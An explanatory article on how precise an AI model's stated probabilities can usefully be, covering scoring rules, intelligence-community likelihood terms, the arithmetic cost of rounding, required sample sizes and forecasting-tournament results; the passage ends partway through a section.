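# How fine-grained an AI system's stated confidence can meaningfully be

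## What it means for a stated probability to be fine-grained

Stated confidence, which researchers also call verbalised confidence, is the probability an AI system gives in its answer, as a word or a number. It is meant to tell readers how far to rely on the answer. It can be coarse or fine. Suppose a user asks a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The model might reply that a cut is "likely", that the chance is 70%, or that the chance is 71.3%.

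A more fine-grained probability excludes more values. On one official US list, "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%. An answer of 70% rules out 60% and 78%, which "likely" allows, and 71.3% also rules out 70% and 72%. A model can easily add digits, but they are useful only if the events it gives 71.3% happen at a different rate from the events it gives 70%.

### Where the number comes from

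A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it. A confidence statement comes about in the same way. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, uses the example "Confidence: 80%". The prefix is fixed, and the number after it is one token from the set 0, 1, …, 100. If the model gives the number $i$ a raw score $f_i$, its probability of writing that number rather than one of the others is

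$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{100} \exp(f_j)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model that writes 80% has a probability of 0.45 on "80", 0.30 on "90" and the remaining 0.25 spread across other numbers. The reader sees only the 80. The 0.45 is a token probability, which is the chance that the model writes "80", not the chance that its answer is right.

The answer itself also has token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers often adjust this product for length, since a long answer would otherwise get a low probability just for being long. This gives a second measure of confidence, which the model never writes down. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication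 in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls this implicit confidence, and calls the confidence stated in the text explicit.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its implicit confidence, which is measured from the token probabilities of its answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, these probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. A stated 70% is therefore not a direct report of an internal probability of 0.70. It remains unsettled which measure better indicates whether an answer is right. Steyvers and Peters report that implicit confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical.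 Most users have access only to stated confidence, because most deployed models hide their token probabilities.

A stated 70% can be a model's confidence in its own answer or its forecast of an event. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds "95%", the number is its confidence that the answer is correct, which can already be checked. A forecast of an interest-rate cut is about a future event, so even the best-informed forecaster has to allow for some uncertainty. A model that picks the most probable of four options should seldom put its own answer below 25%, whereas a forecast can be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Both are scored by comparing the probability with an outcome of 1 or 0, but a result about quiz answers does not automatically apply to forecasts.

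### Scoring a stated probability

A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the things to which it gives a probability of 70% happen or turn out correct, and likewise for its other stated probabilities. Discrimination is the degree to which it gives higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that don't. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

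Two scores measure both properties at once, and lower is better on each. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, the Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$ over all cases. The logarithmic score used here is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Ana, Ben and Cleo each give probabilities for the same twenty events, fourteen of which happen. Ana gives each event 70%. Ben gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, and 50% to the other ten, five of which happen. Cleo divides the events into the same two groups as Ben, but gives 99% to the first group and 70% to the second.

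| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Ben | 90%, 50% | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| Cleo | 99%, 70% | 0.74 | 0.194 | 0.625 |

Ben's Brier score averages the squared errors across both groups. In the upper group, nine errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81 average 0.09, and in the lower group every error is 0.25. Ana's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that forecasts are fine-grained, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving every event the same probability. Cleo's discrimination equals Ben's because discrimination depends only on how the forecasts rank the events.

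Cleo beats Ana on one score and loses on the other because of a single event, which she gave a 99% chance and which did not happen. That event accounts for more than a third of her logarithmic score. Under that score, the penalty for an error at 100% would be infinite. Friedman, Baker and colleagues therefore preferred the Brier score as their main measure in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a study of 888,328 forecasts of world events by human volunteers. Nineteen percent of those forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%.

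Outside researchers have to do most of this scoring for AI systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results in each but no calibration figures.

### Words as ranges

One can treat both verbal and numerical expressions of probability as ways of dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins. Friedman and colleagues do this for the language of US intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we assess" or "we judge" signal that a claim is uncertain but more likely true than not, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and whole percentages make 101.

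A seven-level scale falls between these. It comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two parallel sets of seven terms.

| Term | Parallel term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
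| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

The bins range in width from four points at the two ends of the list to 25 points on either side of the middle. The values 56%, 70% and 71.3% all fall in the "likely" bin. The list has no term for 0 or 100%.

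Coarsening replaces a probability with the representative value of its bin, and the size of the change depends on the scale. If the representative value is the midpoint, 70% becomes 67.5% on the seven-term list, 75% with two equal bins and 83.3% with three. Human forecasts lose accuracy under all of these schemes, and far more with two or three bins than with seven.

The word "confidence" can mislead in the middle scheme, because in intelligence work it officially refers to the soundness of the basis for a judgment, including the quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the topic, rather than to probability. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Most people would estimate a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. A forecaster who knows nothing about two candidates might also give each of them 50%, but with hardly any basis. Although the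 estimates are the same, writing "50.0%" is defensible only for the coin.

In practice, likelihood and confidence get mixed up. National Intelligence University (2024) gives the invented example of an analyst who judges, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is plausible. It would be nonsense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. Senior readers found it confusing to see a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, and ODNI forbids analysts to combine them that way. Some reports drop the likelihood term and give only the confidence level, which readers then take as a probability, so it makes sense to count the three confidence levels as bins. AI researchers nearly always use "confidence" for the probability that an answer is correct, which an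 intelligence analyst would call likelihood.

Some practitioners think even seven bins are too many. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, proposes four, on the grounds that neither a person nor a language model can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This objection overstates the precision Directive 203 requires, since five of its seven bins are at least ten points wide. Mark Lowenthal, in a textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, wondered what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond the analyst's greater conviction, a question that can be answered with data.

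### When a distinction is meaningful

The number of levels a scale offers can differ from the number a forecaster uses and from the number that carry information. The human volunteers could choose any whole percentage, but about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. Language models show more of this round-number clustering. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, offered six models 101 levels, and the models used between 15 and 28. The two models in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) used only multiples of 0.1 on a free numeric scale. The number of levels used is only an upper limit on the number that carry information. For example, if a model switched at random between 85 and 90, the two levels would carry no more information than one.

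The most direct test of whether a distinction carries information is to remove it and see whether the score gets worse. Friedman and colleagues score the original forecasts, round each one to the midpoint of its bin, score them again and report the proportional change. If rounding raises a Brier score from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25%. They call the accuracy lost by rounding the "returns to precision". Merging Ben's 90% and 50% into a single 70% makes his forecasts the same as Ana's and his Brier score 24% worse, so his distinction carries information.

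Returns to precision can also be negative. Someone who gives 100% to claims that are true 85% of the time has a Brier score of 0.150. Rounding those forecasts to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, improves the score to 0.128 because it happens to correct the overconfidence. The test is therefore a flawed measure of information, since the change in score combines the information lost to rounding with any calibration errors that rounding corrects by accident.

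Another approach is to compare the hit rates of neighbouring values, for example by checking whether things given 80% come true more often than things given 70%. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting observed frequency against stated probability. The traditional version first groups forecasts into bins, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that the diagram can change with the analyst's choice of bins. Their method instead derives the bins from the data, by assuming that hit rates should never fall as stated probabilities rise and pooling neighbouring values that break this rule. Suppose equally large groups of forecasts at 60%, 70% and 80% have hit rates of 58%, 74% and 70%. The last two are out of order, so the method merges them at 72%, and three stated levels become two. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes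 that each flat stretch of the resulting curve works as a bin whose forecasts share one event frequency.

Comparing hit rates can take a lot of data. By the two-standard-error rule of thumb, distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 70% takes roughly 180 cases at each value, so Lowenthal's question is practical to answer. Distinguishing 70% from 71.3% takes nearly 10,000 at each. With fewer cases, a flat stretch in the hit rates may only mean that the sample was too small to show a real difference.

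The remaining test is whether the stated probability stays about the same when the question is repeated or slightly reworded. If a system says 64% one time and 77% the next, the last digit in 71.3% is meaningless to a reader who has only one reply. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency as robustness, which is how little the confidence changes when the prompt is reworded, and stability, which is how little it changes across answers with the same meaning. Both equal 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence values, so a perfect score is 1.00.

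A system can give the same probability each time it is asked a question without being able to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues included an estimator that always returned 0.5 on questions with an average success rate of one half. Its stability was 1.00, the highest possible score, and its calibration error was zero, but its discrimination was 0.50, which is no better than chance. They also found that robustness and stability were largely independent of calibration and discrimination across 11 real language models.

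A model can also fail the repetition test and still state meaningfully fine-grained probabilities. Its number might vary by several points when the same question is repeated, yet over thousands of questions its answers at 80% might be right more often than its answers at 75%. Averaging several replies could then give a finer estimate than any single reply. Hit rates and scores can also disagree. Cleo's two levels have very different hit rates, 90% and 50%, so the distinction between them is real, even though both numbers are wrong and a reader who took the 99% literally would be badly misled.

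## The arithmetic of rounding a probability

The cost of rounding depends on how far it moves a probability and on how accurate the probability was to begin with. Suppose a forecaster gives probability $p$ to each event in a large group, and a fraction $q$ of those events happen. An editor then replaces $p$ with $m$, the representative value of its bin. For any stated value $x$, the expected Brier score is

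$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ reflects how unpredictable the events are, and it stays the same whatever the forecaster states. The term $(x-q)^2$ is the penalty for missing the true frequency, and *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the same expression for it. Subtracting the score for $p$ from the score for $m$ leaves the expected change due to rounding:

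$$\Delta = (m-q)^2 - (p-q)^2$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that rounding made the score worse.

The penalty is the square of the error, so small errors incur very small penalties. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring prediction tournaments, notes that an error of ten percentage points incurs a penalty of 0.01. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

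If the forecasts are calibrated, $p$ equals $q$ and the loss from rounding is the squared rounding distance, $(m-p)^2$. Moving 70% to 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely" on the US intelligence list, adds a loss of 0.0006. Moving 78% to the same midpoint adds 0.011, almost 18 times as much. When forecasts spread evenly across a bin of width $w$, the loss averages $w^2/12$, so halving the bin width cuts the average loss to a quarter.

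| Scale | Bin width or step | Average cost in Brier score | Increase over the unrounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 50 points | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| Three bins | 33.3 points | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| Seven equal bins | 14.3 points | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| Steps of ten | 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Steps of five | 5 points | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Whole percentages | 1 point | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

The last column assumes perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which score 0.167 before rounding. For a forecaster who scores 0.03, the same 0.0017 would be a loss of nearly 6%, so the relative loss from rounding tends to be larger for better forecasters.

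If forecasts are evenly spread, unequal bins produce more rounding error than the same number of equal bins. Between 1% and 99%, the seven official terms give an average squared rounding error of about 0.0033, twice that of seven equal bins. About 80% of that error comes from "likely" and "unlikely", which are each 25 points wide. The official list does better when most forecasts lie near 0 or 100%, where its bins are narrow.

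### When rounding improves the score

A forecaster who says 100% and is right 93% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.0049 for overconfidence. Rounding to seven equal bins changes the 100% to 92.9% and removes nearly all of the penalty. Rounding helps whenever the rounded value $m$ is closer to the true frequency than the stated probability $p$ was. Friedman and colleagues found a small median gain of this kind for the most extreme forecasts of their ordinary volunteers.

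Such a gain doesn't show that fine distinctions are useless. Suppose the same forecaster also says 90% equally often, and is right 83% of those times. Both values fall in the top seventh of the scale, so rounding turns both into 92.9%. The average penalty stays at about 0.0049, because a loss on the 90% forecasts offsets the gain on the 100% forecasts. Subtracting seven points from every forecast would remove the penalty and keep the forecasts ten points apart, matching the difference in hit rates.

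An AI system's probabilities can be so biased that they hide real discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had discrimination of 0.737 and 0.752, well above chance, but their probabilities were systematically too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Rescaling the probabilities without changing their order kept discrimination the same and brought calibration close to that of a model trained for the task, but it required hypotheses whose truth was already known.

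One can separate the information lost in a bin from the bias that rounding happens to correct. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what happens when each forecast is replaced by the average forecast in its bin, which leaves the average level of the forecasts unchanged. In their terms, the Brier score changes by

$$\Delta = 2\,\mathrm{cov}(p, y) - \mathrm{var}(p)$$

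where $y$ is the outcome and both quantities are averages of their within-bin values. Dividing by the variance gives a simple test. Let $\beta$ be the number of points by which the hit rate rises, within a bin, for each one-point rise in the stated probability. Then $\Delta = (2\beta - 1)\,\mathrm{var}(p)$, and rounding hurts if $\beta$ is above one half. With calibrated forecasts $\beta$ is 1, and for evenly spread forecasts the formula returns the familiar $w^2/12$. If the differences within a bin are pure noise, $\beta$ is 0 and rounding gains exactly as much as it would otherwise have lost. For steps of five points, the most that is at stake on average is therefore about 0.0002 in either direction.

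Stephenson and colleagues applied their decomposition to 4,928 forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific would be above normal. The Brier score was 0.19 without binning, and sorting the forecasts into a few bins worsened it by up to 25%.

### Random error in the stated number

A forecaster can be right on average and still miss the true frequency by a different amount each time. Suppose these random errors have a standard deviation of $s$. They cost $s^2$ before any rounding. If the true frequencies are evenly spread, the rounding error is unrelated to the random error, and the two costs add up:

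$$\text{expected penalty} = s^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}$$

With $s = 0.08$, or eight percentage points, random error alone produces a mean squared error of 0.0064. Rounding to steps of five points adds about 0.0002, an increase of 3%. Rounding to steps of 14 points adds about 0.0016, an increase of roughly a quarter. At steps of about 28 points, rounding would add as much mean squared error as the random error does.

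Two standards for physical measurement treat the two errors differently. One adds their variances, as above, and the other keeps only the larger error. *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements* (Phillips, Toman and Estler, 2008) compared the standards in simulations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Adding the variances worked better on average, although it too was only approximate.

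Averaging several replies reduces random error but not bias. If the errors in four replies are independent, averaging them cuts the penalty from 0.0064 to 0.0016, and rounding the average to seven bins then adds a penalty about as large as the one that remains. How much averaging helps with a real model depends on how widely its replies vary.

Averaging replies can also recover digits lost to rounding, but only if the replies vary enough. Suppose a system's underlying estimate is 72% and it rounds every reply to the nearest ten. With a random error of one point, almost every reply is 70%, so averaging can't recover the 72%. With an error of eight points, the replies include 60%, 70%, 80% and occasionally other values, and their average approaches 72%. Phillips and colleagues found that averages stay biased towards the nearest rounding step when the random error is less than about half a step.

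According to the same study, manufacturers of digital calipers, which measure small lengths, typically choose a display step coarse enough that repeated measurements give nearly the same reading. An extra digit would in principle make the instrument more accurate, but customers often take an unchanging reading as a sign of quality. Likewise, a model's underlying estimate may vary even if it answers 80% every time.

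### Digits finer than the error

The difference between 68% and 72% carries some information even when a forecaster's typical error is eight points. If true frequencies are evenly spread and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the event given 72% is actually the more likely one about 64% of the time. That is too unreliable to settle a single comparison, but over many comparisons it is more accurate than guessing.

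*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) makes the argument with an analogy to anti-aliasing. Graphics software gives pixels along a diagonal edge an intermediate shade, so the edge looks smoother than the pixel grid would otherwise allow. Similarly, a forecaster who can tell 10% from 15% but nothing finer might be unsure which applies, lean towards 10%, and say 12%. If the forecaster puts a 60% chance on 10% being the right level and a 40% chance on 15%, the right forecast is exactly 12%. Rounding it to 10% adds 0.0004 to the expected squared error and hides the forecaster's doubt about which level is right.

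"Accurate to the nearest 10%" describes the size of the error around the stated number. It doesn't justify rounding to the nearest 10%, because rounding adds another error. Lewis also doubts that forecasters think in a few evenly spaced levels, with every value in between being noise. He finds it more plausible that error shrinks gradually as skill improves, which leaves no natural step size below which the digits stop being informative.

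The argument has limits. Suppose true frequencies vary across a set of questions with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the stated probabilities add random error of standard deviation $s$, and both roughly follow a bell curve. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

With $\tau = 0.20$ and $s = 0.08$, $\beta$ is 0.86, so rounding still worsens the score. If $s$ exceeds $\tau$, $\beta$ falls below one half and rounding to the bin average improves the score. Even then, moving every forecast towards the overall average while keeping their order works better. Rounding is also harmless or slightly helpful if the last digit is unrelated to the outcome, for example because a model picks 72 or 73 out of habit. This has to be tested for each system.

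Lewis says that rounding whole percentages to the nearest 10% loses half of the information. That is fair as a count of digits, but the rounding worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0008 if the forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread. His proposal doesn't depend on that claim. He would give the best estimate unrounded and state separately how much it might change, as in "12%, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by six points". This tells the reader more than "roughly 10%", which leaves both the estimate and its reliability vague.

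### Very small and very large probabilities

The Brier score is nearly blind to differences between small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, ten times too high. The expected Brier penalty is only 0.00008. The expected logarithmic penalty is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} \approx 0.0067$$

This nearly doubles the logarithmic score, from 0.0079 to 0.0146, whereas the Brier score gets only 8% worse.

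The direction of the error also matters for the logarithmic score. If the true probability is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the logarithmic penalty rises to 0.0141. The Brier penalty is still 0.00008, because the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. MacKay explains the difference by how sharply each score penalises a small error around the true probability $q$. The Brier score's sharpness is the same at every $q$, while the logarithmic score's is proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$, which makes its penalty for a very small error about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

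Rounding a small probability to zero is the worst case, because the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite if the event can happen at all. The Brier score can reward such rounding. If the true frequency is 1%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 2.5%, although only the 2.5% forecast allows for the event. Jewson's *The problem with the Brier score* rejects the score because it can favour the intuitively worse of two forecasts. MacKay's department at the University of York switched its football tournament to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished on minus infinity.

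Researchers often avoid infinite penalties by setting a floor on probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. They raised any probability below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered any above 99.9% to 99.9%, which limits the logarithmic penalty to about 6.9. A floor is sensible for most news questions, but it makes a forecast of one in a million indistinguishable from one in a thousand.

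Some risks require much finer distinctions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the chance that a model produces a particular rare output, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At that scale, squared error doesn't reflect how large a mistake is relative to the true probability, and the logarithmic losses used in earlier work are undefined for an estimate of zero. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

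It makes more sense to round small probabilities on a log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where equal steps multiply the odds by a constant factor. Going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04, while going from 1% to 0.1% is a step of 2.3. A forecaster who rounded to the series 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% would keep the relative error roughly constant and would never reach zero. The same scale works near 100%, where going from 99% to 99.9% reduces the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten.

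Log-odds are also a common scale for correcting biased forecasts. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, and multiplying their log-odds by a number above 1 moves them away from 50% without changing their order. A factor of $\sqrt{3}$ turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, shows that this multiplication is a special case of Platt scaling, which can also shift every forecast up or down.

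A correction that suits one system can harm another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to averaged forecasts from language models, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that a single model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Its correction therefore allowed a separate shift for each source.

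### When a decision depends on the number

Average scores can understate how much rounding harms a particular reader. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule for testing language models. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

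Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above 90%. A model that is right 94% of the time on some kind of question gains an average of 0.4 points per question by answering. If it rounds its confidence to "very likely", with a midpoint of 87.5%, it will decline to answer and lose that gain, though the same rounding worsens its average Brier score by only 0.004. With a threshold of 50%, the model would answer at either 94% or 87.5%, so rounding would lose no points. Rounding changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the original number and the rounded one.

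Small probabilities can raise the same problem. A precaution that costs \$1,000 and would prevent a loss of \$200,000 is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%. Rounding a 0.1% chance up to 1% leads the reader to buy the precaution, at an expected net loss of \$800.

Whoever states a probability rarely knows the reader's threshold. Suppose that acting pays $1-t$ if the event happens and costs $t$ if it doesn't, so that the expected gain is $q-t$. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss from using $m$ in place of a correct $q$ is

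$$\int_m^q (q-t)\,dt = \frac{(q-m)^2}{2}$$

This is half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score is a reasonable guide when thresholds could be anywhere, but a poor one when many readers' thresholds fall in the same narrow range.

Lewis argues that if rounding 12% to 10% would change a decision, that is a reason to improve the estimate. This answers the objection that such a decision is too fragile to trust anyway. If there is no time to improve the estimate, the unrounded number is still a slightly better basis for the decision. Rounding errors also carry forward when an analyst multiplies estimates. Replacing 12% with 10% at one step makes the final product a sixth too low.

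### How much data it takes to tell neighbouring values apart

How many outcomes a comparison of hit rates needs depends mainly on the gap between them. *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups*, an online statistics guide, gives the standard formula for the number of cases needed at each value:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\bar q(1-\bar q)} + 0.84\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)}}{q_1-q_2}\right)^2$$

$q_1$ and $q_2$ are the true hit rates, and $\bar q$ is their average. The factor 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the factor 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power).

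| True hit rates | Resolved cases needed at each value |
|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 295 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 71.3% | 19,300 |
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives the figure for 70% and 80%, and the others follow from the formula. They are about twice as large as those from the two-standard-error rule of thumb, because a study that only just meets that rule has roughly an even chance of missing a real difference. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a gap one fifth as wide takes about 25 times as many cases. One-point differences are easier to detect near the ends of the scale, where outcomes vary less, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% again takes a very large number of cases.

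Studies smaller than this will usually miss the difference even if it is real. UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* calculates the power to distinguish hit rates of 25% and 30%, which is the same problem as 70% and 75% with successes and failures swapped. With 300 cases at each value, the power is only 0.28, so a study that size would miss the difference 72% of the time. Lewis also cites low power to explain why tests found no measurable harm from rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to the nearest 10%.

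Comparing scores before and after rounding uses the data more efficiently because it pools evidence from the whole scale. MacKay shows that if two sets of forecasts typically differ by $\delta$, the difference between their average Brier scores over $N$ independent events has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. For calibrated, evenly spread forecasts and their rounded versions, $\delta^2$ and the expected loss both equal $w^2/12$. The expected loss therefore reaches two standard deviations after at most $4/\delta^2$ events, which is about 190 events for two bins, 430 for three, 2,400 for seven and 19,000 for steps of five points.

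These counts refer to separate events. A thousand forecasts of the same election can be checked against only one outcome. Friedman and colleagues had forecasts on just 380 questions, so they used the question, rather than the individual forecast, as their unit of analysis.

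## What rounding cost human forecasters

US intelligence analysts have long avoided numerical probabilities, arguing that they convey false precision. In a 2007 report on Iraq, the National Intelligence Council explained that it used words because numbers would imply "more rigor than we intend". Lowenthal, in the textbook quoted earlier, warned that a number can suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist". If they are right, and the difference between 60% and 70% reflects only the analyst's mood, rounding should not make forecasts less accurate.

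Friedman and colleagues tested this on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA chose questions that mattered to foreign policy, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date or whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate. It did not try to pick questions that suited statistical models, so most of the forecasts rested on judgment.

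The analysis covers 1,832 people who made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. They made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, an average of about 485 each. Their average age was 40. Of the group, 83% were men and 57% had postgraduate training. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams and gave a random subset an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead of the others in later years.

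For each question, the researchers calculated how much, in percent, rounding forecasts to bin midpoints raised a group's average Brier score. They rounded a forecast on the border between two bins up or down at random, so with two bins a 50% forecast became either 25% or 75%.

### The size of the loss

| Scale after rounding | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
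|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official terms (seven unequal bins) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Before rounding, the Brier score averaged 0.153 for all forecasters and 0.093 for superforecasters. Every loss in the table is statistically significant except the mean loss of 1.9% for seven equal bins.

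Rounding to two or three bins greatly reduced accuracy for every group. Even untrained people working alone, the weakest group, lost 15% of their accuracy on average when two bins replaced their numbers, and trained teams lost 49%. With the seven official terms, the same two groups lost only 0.5% and 0.8%. The results are therefore a strong case against using "we assess" and "moderate confidence" to convey probability, but a much weaker one against a seven-word scale that analysts apply consistently. An organisation whose forecasters resemble the average volunteer would lose less than 1% of its accuracy by using the official terms.

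The official terms, with their narrow end bins, beat seven equal bins on average because the volunteers made many forecasts near 0 and 100%. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), rounding to the official terms worsened the score on 72% of questions, rounding to seven equal bins on 68%, and rounding to either two or three bins on 86%.

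The draft used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. Its mean losses, in the order of the table, were 0.7%, 1.8%, 10.8% and 29.2% for all forecasters and 6.0%, 37.7%, 219.9% and 521.4% for superforecasters. These are close to the published results, so adding 92 questions changed little. However, the two versions share most of their data, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

### Why the superforecasters' percentages are so large

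The 562% loss is an average of percentage losses, one for each question, so a few questions with scores near zero can dominate it. It cannot be the rise in superforecasters' average score. A rise that large would take the average from 0.093 to 0.62, but a forecast of 25% or 75% can never score worse than 0.5625.

Suppose everyone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of about 15,500%. On a second question, everyone gives 40% to an event that doesn't happen, and the same rounding improves the score from 0.16 to 0.0625, a fall of 61%. The mean of the two percentage changes is a loss of more than 7,700%, even though the average Brier score improved from 0.080 to 0.0625. This happens because a score can improve by at most 100%, while the percentage by which it can worsen has no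 upper limit.

The most extreme cases in the draft are what Friedman and colleagues call "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing date. Superforecasters' median score on these was 0.0002, and rounding them to two bins produced a mean loss of over 80,000%. The researchers had to drop four questions on which every superforecaster had said 0%, because the percentage loss would have been infinite. They concluded that excluding lay-ups had a limited effect on the overall results. That is fair for the medians, but excluding lay-ups cut superforecasters' mean loss from 521% to 330% with two bins and from 38% to 22% with seven equal bins.

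The medians are a better guide to the typical question. On a question where superforecasters had their median score of 0.032, a loss of 1.7% is about 0.0005 and a loss of 10.2% is about 0.003. With three bins the loss would be about 0.018, and with two bins 0.045. The significance tests on the means also avoid the problem, because they compare Brier scores rather than percentages. The finding that rounding hurt superforecasters therefore stands, but the table does not show that precise numbers made them six times as accurate.

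### Where on the scale precision paid

Friedman and colleagues also applied the seven equal bins to each part of the scale separately. They treated a 10% forecast that something would happen as a 90% forecast that it wouldn't, so the results for the two halves are identical.

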